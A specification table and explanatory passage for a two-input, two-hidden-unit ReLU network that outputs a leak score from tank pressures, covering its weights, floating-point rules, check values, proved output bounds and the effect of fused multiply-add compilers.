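| Inputs | x1: pressure in tank A; x2: pressure in tank B; both from 0 to 8 bar, divided by 8 |
| Invalid inputs | Separate software rejects scaled values below 0 or above 1 |
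| Layers | Fully connected, 2 inputs to 2 units; fully connected, 2 inputs to 1 output |
| Activations | max(0, z) on both hidden units; none on the output |
| Connections | In sequence, with no skip or recurrent connections |
| Initial state | None |
| Number format | 32-bit floating point; round to nearest after every operation, ties to even |
| Order of operations | Multiply inputs by weights, add the products, add the bias last; no fused multiply-add |
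| Parameters, in file order | Hidden weights 1, −1, 1, 1; hidden biases 0, −1; output weights 1, 1; output bias 0 |
| Parameter file | tank_v3.bin, 36 bytes, lowest byte first; checksum in the release log |
| Exchange file | tank_v3.onnx, operator set 13, operators Gemm and Relu; checker run after export; checksum in the release log |
| Output | Leak score from 0 to 1, without a unit; separate software raises an alarm above 0.7 |
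| Check values | (0.875, 0.375) → 0.75; (0.5, 0.25) → 0.25; (0.5, 1) → 0.5; (0.25, 0.5) → 0; (1, 1) → 1; (0.6, 0.7) → 0.29999995 |
| Permitted difference from the trained network | None |
| Proved property | In exact arithmetic, the output stays between 0 and 1 for all permitted inputs |
| Rejected alternatives | One linear layer: too many false alarms. Three hidden units: no gain in accuracy. Tanh: harder to verify |

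The first four check values cover the four combinations of active and inactive hidden units. Their inputs are exact in binary arithmetic, so a wrong answer cannot be due to rounding. The fifth would reveal the faulty network from the start of the report, which outputs 0 at (1, 1). The last detects a program that adds the bias first.

Suppose the team wants to use a compiler that applies fused multiply-add. The network's outputs would not change, because all its weights are 1 or −1 and the products need no rounding. If the team then retrained the network and one weight became 0.97, products with that weight would need rounding and the two compilers could give different results. The layers and the number of operations would be the same, but the team would have to repeat the proof, calculate new check values and compare the deployed network with the trained one again.
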